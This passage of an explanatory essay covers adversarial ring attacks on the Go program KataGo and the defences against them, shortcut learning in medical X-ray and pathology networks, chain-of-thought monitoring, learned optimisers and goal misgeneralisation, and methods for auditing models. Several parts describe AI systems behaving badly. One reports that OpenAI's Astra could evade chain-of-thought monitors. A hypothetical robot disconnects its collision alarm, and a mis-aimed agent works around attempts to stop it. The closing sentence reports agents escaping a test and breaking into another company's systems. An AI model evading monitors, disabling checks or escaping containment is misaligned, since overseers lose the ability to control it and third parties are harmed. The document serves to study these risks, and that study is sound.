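The channels therefore seem to carry a signal related to rings, but the researchers did not edit them to see whether KataGo's judgement changed. They also warn that the error may start in earlier layers, where the original and retrained versions already differed. None of their findings show that the network adds up liberties, so the double counting is still inferred from KataGo's behaviour and design.

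Researchers could insert these channels' activity from the broken ring while KataGo evaluates the closed one. If KataGo's estimate became accurate, the channels would be part of the cause. To test the double counting, researchers would first need to find an internal tally of liberties. They could then fill one liberty of a ring and check whether the tally falls by more than one. In the example above, double counting would make it fall by about four.

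### Why deeper search helps only partly

KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, so it has a perfect transition model. But it can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it uses the network to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the network still rates the ring as safe in those positions, the search won't favor moves that defend it. The search can correct the mistake only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture or a position that the network evaluates correctly.

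Wang and colleagues tested this on ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker. In each game, they returned to the last position from which KataGo could still have won and gave KataGo more search visits. It had chosen a losing move in all ten positions with the original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

An attacker trained against deeper search can learn to set longer traps. In games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. When KataGo used 10 million visits and lost to the fully trained attacker, the average was 8.4 moves. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

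### Three defences

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start about 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with rings, many of which he had edited by hand. The original attacker soon stopped winning against versions of KataGo that used search. But after more training, the attacker won 47 percent of its games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defence:

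| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's practice on rings, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's practice on rings, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's practice on rings, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | ring, attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
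| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this. KataGo's network makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves this rule forbids.

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker in the nine-round experiment did well at 512 visits but won only 4 percent of games at 4,096. The attacker from the ninth round, however, still won often at much higher visit counts. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think practice against a much larger collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find the attacks with less computing power.

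So far, what defenders learn about one kind of ring doesn't carry over well to others. Across the nine rounds, the attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People find all these variations about equally easy to defend against. The defender usually learned to beat the latest attacker, but the next attacker could often beat it with a different ring. This suggests that the defender learned rules for particular kinds of ring rather than a general way to judge them.

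### What the transformer shows about the cause

Tseng and colleagues conclude from the vision transformer's losses that convolution does not cause the weakness. Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, so the two kinds of network seem to share the same error.

That result counts against the simplest version of Wu's explanation, in which the network misjudges rings because its design only lets it pass information between neighbouring points. But a transformer might also learn to pass information along a group if this gives the right answer in nearly every training game. Similarly, Lukoianov and colleagues found that training pictures made image generators rely on nearby pixels even when the networks' design didn't require it.

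The transformer was also weaker than KataGo, reaching about the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. It had 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might not have the vulnerability.

KataGo has had transformer networks since the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. As of early October 2026, no study appears to have tested new ring attacks on them.

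### Why self-play missed it

KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it had little chance to discover the error. Both sides used the same network, so when it rated a ring as safe, the ring's owner didn't defend it and the opponent had no reason to attack it. The ring usually survived, which seemed to confirm the rating. Large rings are also rare in normal games, so misjudging them hardly affected KataGo's overall results. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a variety of opponents instead, but they did not test this.

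Humans have blind spots too, but nobody has been able to look for them by playing millions of games against a copy of a professional that doesn't learn. Such a search might well find a strategy that beats the professional every time, so KataGo's defeat doesn't prove that human judgement is free of similar gaps.

People and KataGo differ more clearly in how they recover from a loss. A person who has lost a large ring can watch for the same danger in the next game, even if the ring has a different shape. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain the defence to a novice. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on rings for well over a year, including positions from two of the newer attacks, but it still lost more than half its games to the next attacker.

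## What are the risks of deploying a capable system whose reasoning is poorly understood?

When KataGo misjudged rings of stones, it only lost games. A similar flaw in a medical system could harm patients, and ordinary tests might not reveal it. Any explanations the system gives for its answers may be wrong, and any plans it makes may serve a goal its developers never intended.

### The network that recognised the hospital

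In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested whether networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays still work at hospitals that supplied none of their training data. The X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect network.

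A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also scored lower when tested on each source separately, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The likely reason is that 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1 percent of those from the NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia but only 20 percent of the X-rays without it. A rule that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai X-ray higher than every NIH X-ray reaches an AUC of 0.861, though it is useless within a single hospital. Networks can easily learn such a rule, since one trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from these two places.

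To check this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own hospitals. A roughly tenfold difference raised its score on its own hospitals, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. (Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures from there are rough.)

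Several of the same researchers found a more extreme case a year later. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then chose test X-rays so that patients with and without fractures were alike in age, sex, recent falls, scanner and other details of their care. The AUC fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

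When they ran a similar test on another group's fracture network, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer details to balance. A high score can therefore be genuine, but we can't tell from an ordinary test whether it is.

Shortcuts can also mislead doctors when they make a network's score more accurate. If the score is high partly because the X-ray contains signs of a recent fall, a doctor who already knows about the fall will count it twice.

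### Do shortcuts persist in newer systems?

Many newer tools for diagnosing cancer start from a pathology foundation model, a general-purpose network trained on microscope images of tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of these models and found that all of them strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. Images differ between centres partly because the centres stain tissue differently. When classifiers built on the models mistook one type of cancer for another, it was often because the image resembled images of the other type from the same centre.

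*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison by Kömen and colleagues, which found that none of 20 models was fully robust to such differences. Standardising the stains and correcting the models' encodings did not fully solve the problem. Researchers are now trying to train the centre's signature out of the models, as in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

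Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with a drain and 0.770 on those without. The network therefore worked best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

According to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,016 medical devices that use AI by December 2024, 777 of them in radiology, and a new scanner or scanning protocol can make such tools less accurate. The studies above are good evidence that shortcuts still form, but they tested research models and components, not cleared products, and don't show how often shortcuts harm patients.

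Engineers sometimes deploy a heuristic knowing that it performs badly in some cases. Microsoft routes network traffic with a rule that sends small flows along their shortest paths and then optimises the rest. The rule does badly when many small flows take up the capacity of links that a few large flows also need. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, report that such demand can lower performance by 30 percent, and that Microsoft used the rule anyway because this pattern is less common.

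Karimi and colleagues could search for the rule's worst cases because its mathematical form is known. Random samples might have missed those cases, and a good average would have hidden them. Nobody has a comparably short description of a large trained network.

### What written reasoning reveals

A system's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. When asked how it had done an addition, Claude described carrying the 1, but it had used a different method. Steps written before the answer are better evidence, so developers monitor the chain of thought for signs of unwanted behaviour. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

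In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions.

The company says this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, it concludes that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "As the models become more capable, understanding exactly what they can do gets harder."

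The results on ring puzzles suggest that written steps should remain informative when a problem takes more steps than a network can carry out in one pass, because the model then has to write down something it can build on. The written steps may have little to do with the answer if one pass is enough. OpenAI's findings fit this pattern, since Bensinger reports that Astra can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems.

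But this protection will weaken if future networks can do more in a single pass. The steps also don't have to be understandable to people, although OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra's reasoning is hidden in unrelated text.

### Learned rules or an internal search

Monitoring would matter less if we could predict how a system will behave in untested situations. Its behaviour there depends partly on whether it follows rules tied to familiar situations or searches internally for ways to reach a goal.

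*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the designer did the searching. Training can likewise produce a network that applies well-tuned rules without searching, or it can produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that does its own searching, like the Sokoban agent.

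Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour a network that searches. They measure effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training can spend P bits on N situations that each need a different response. Building a network that can contribute x bits of search in every situation costs f(x) of those bits, so the total for each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

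If P is 1,000, building a search that adds 20 bits per situation might use 500 of it. With 10 situations, rules alone would then provide 100 bits per situation, while rules and search together would provide 70. With 100 situations, rules alone would provide 10 and the combination 25. The combination provides more once there are more than 25 situations.

Another argument is that training tends to favour compact solutions. A procedure for finding a way through any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so a network might learn the general procedure even if it trained on only one maze.

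In the same paper, Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons to expect the opposite. Searching takes time whenever the network runs, so pressure for fast answers favours ready-made rules. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may not produce a search procedure if a partial one is useless. They call their formula a toy model.

Some AI safety researchers think that even very capable systems will act almost entirely on learned rules. Comparing the consequences of every action is slow, and in the real world there are too many to consider. Training can take long-term effects into account once and produce a rule that is quick to apply, just as people pull their hand away from a hot stove without thinking about the burn. On this view, a system may search to choose a chess move or plan a trip, but it won't direct everything it does towards one overall goal.

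The arithmetic neurons in language models support this view, but it is hard to refute in general because any search, including the Sokoban agent's planning, can be broken down into simple rules. The view is testable only if it limits how the rules combine or specifies where they will fail.

Other researchers expect the rules to come first and a general problem-solver to organise them later. Each rule initially encodes a little information about the world. Pooling this information improves predictions, so a shared world model develops. A planner that uses this model can then infer a goal from the system's existing behaviour.

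Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to slow down near people, at corners and around glass. A planner might infer from these habits that the goal is to avoid collisions, and start using an empty aisle. But the same habits fit the goal of never setting off the collision alarm, which the robot could achieve by disconnecting the alarm. This argument is mostly theoretical so far.

### When the doors turn blue

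Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. Its developers then move it to mazes with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors.

An agent that searches should find efficient routes in the new mazes too. It will succeed if its goal is to reach a door, but if its goal is to reach something red, it will go to a red object and look for a detour if we block its way.

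An agent that relies on rules such as "turn towards red" will probably do well where the corridors look familiar and fail unpredictably elsewhere, perhaps by walking back and forth between two red objects. If a planner has formed on top of these rules, the agent will probably follow the rules in familiar corridors and plan where they don't help. Its goal would then depend on what the planner had inferred from the rules, so tests run before the planner formed would be a poor guide to that goal.

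An agent that searches for the wrong thing is more worrying in one respect than one that follows rules, because it applies all its skill to the wrong goal and may work around attempts to stop it. But with the right goal, an agent that searches can cope with dangers that no rule covers. A single goal may also be easier to find and correct than thousands of rules.

A system that follows learned rules without pursuing a goal can also do serious harm. For example, a network can miss pneumonia because it relies on signs of which hospital an X-ray came from. Adding search doesn't necessarily fix the faults in learned rules. KataGo searches ahead, but it has still lost circular groups of stones that it should have protected. So neither kind of system is clearly safer.

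### Checking the answer instead

We can sometimes check a system's answer without understanding its reasoning. The clearest case is a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a careful search or a lucky guess.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) notes the company's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians will have to check those results in the usual way. Even with a formal proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

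Some answers are also much harder to check than others. We can quickly confirm that a round trip visits all 500 cities, but no known method can always quickly confirm that it is the shortest. For many practical questions, we can't write down a formal statement to check, so no proof checker can determine whether a patient has pneumonia or whether an email will offend its reader. If an action can't be undone, we must check the answer before acting.

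### Looking for shortcuts inside

Interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, could reveal a shortcut before it causes harm. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an audit of a network that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays in which every positive case had a chest drain. For each feature of the network's internal activity, an AI auditor looks at the five training X-rays where that feature is most active, with the relevant patches highlighted. It then scores the feature from 0, for real evidence of disease, to 10, for a clear shortcut.

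A chest drain is easy to recognise, but in the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, many parts of the image indicated which hospital it came from, so an auditor might have no single object to point to. The five strongest examples may also differ from the weaker ones. Researchers would still have to delete a suspicious feature to learn whether it affects the diagnosis.

Showing that a network contains no dangerous shortcut or goal is even harder. Researchers could not explain every channel even in the tiny Sokoban agent, so auditors who find no such shortcut or goal in a large model may have missed one.

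### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. Ten thousand random tests would have only about a 1 percent chance of including a failure, but with millions of users the system would fail every day. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate such rare failures from a network's weights, without waiting for one to appear. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes a plan to build an estimator that a network can't fool, then train the network until the estimated risk is acceptably small.

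For example, suppose a network fails whenever the sum of 100 internal signals exceeds 50, and each signal follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the signals are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 10, so the network fails only when the sum is more than five standard deviations above its average. This happens about once in 3.5 million cases, which we can calculate without running the network.

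But training may have linked the signals. If they still follow bell curves and each pair has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum rises to about 33, and the network fails about once in 15 cases. An estimator that misses these correlations would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 200,000.

ARC's method for simple networks likewise works out the statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. It estimates a network's average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs does, on average across networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because they have learned structure. The researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to find such structure and add it to an estimate in even one non-trivial case. ARC hopes to record the structure as it forms during training, because recovering it from the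 finished weights may be impossible.

Real inputs are another problem, since people's requests don't follow a bell curve, and ARC has spent little time on this so far. ARC also hopes to detect when a network gives a good answer for the wrong reason, as the pneumonia network did, but nobody has yet stated this goal as a precise mathematical claim. Finally, somebody has to define what counts as a catastrophe before anyone can estimate how likely it is.

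### Useful tools that nobody understands

None of these methods can yet explain a large network completely, but that isn't always a reason not to use one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Good trials can show that a treatment helps even if nobody knows why, and withholding it until someone finds out would harm the patients it could have helped. The same goes for a network that reliably finds hip fractures, since doctors often miss them on X-rays and late treatment leads to worse outcomes.

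The comparison with drugs has limits. Unlike aspirin, the pneumonia network worked differently in New York and Indiana. Developers may also replace a model within months, before a long trial of it could finish. And a capable model might behave differently because it is in a trial, which a drug can't do.

Opaque tools are therefore easiest to justify when people can quickly find and correct their mistakes. A hospital can compare a network's diagnoses with what doctors later find, retest the network after buying a new scanner, and switch it off if it gets worse. Agents that act on their own across the internet are harder to justify on these grounds. Bensinger reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems.
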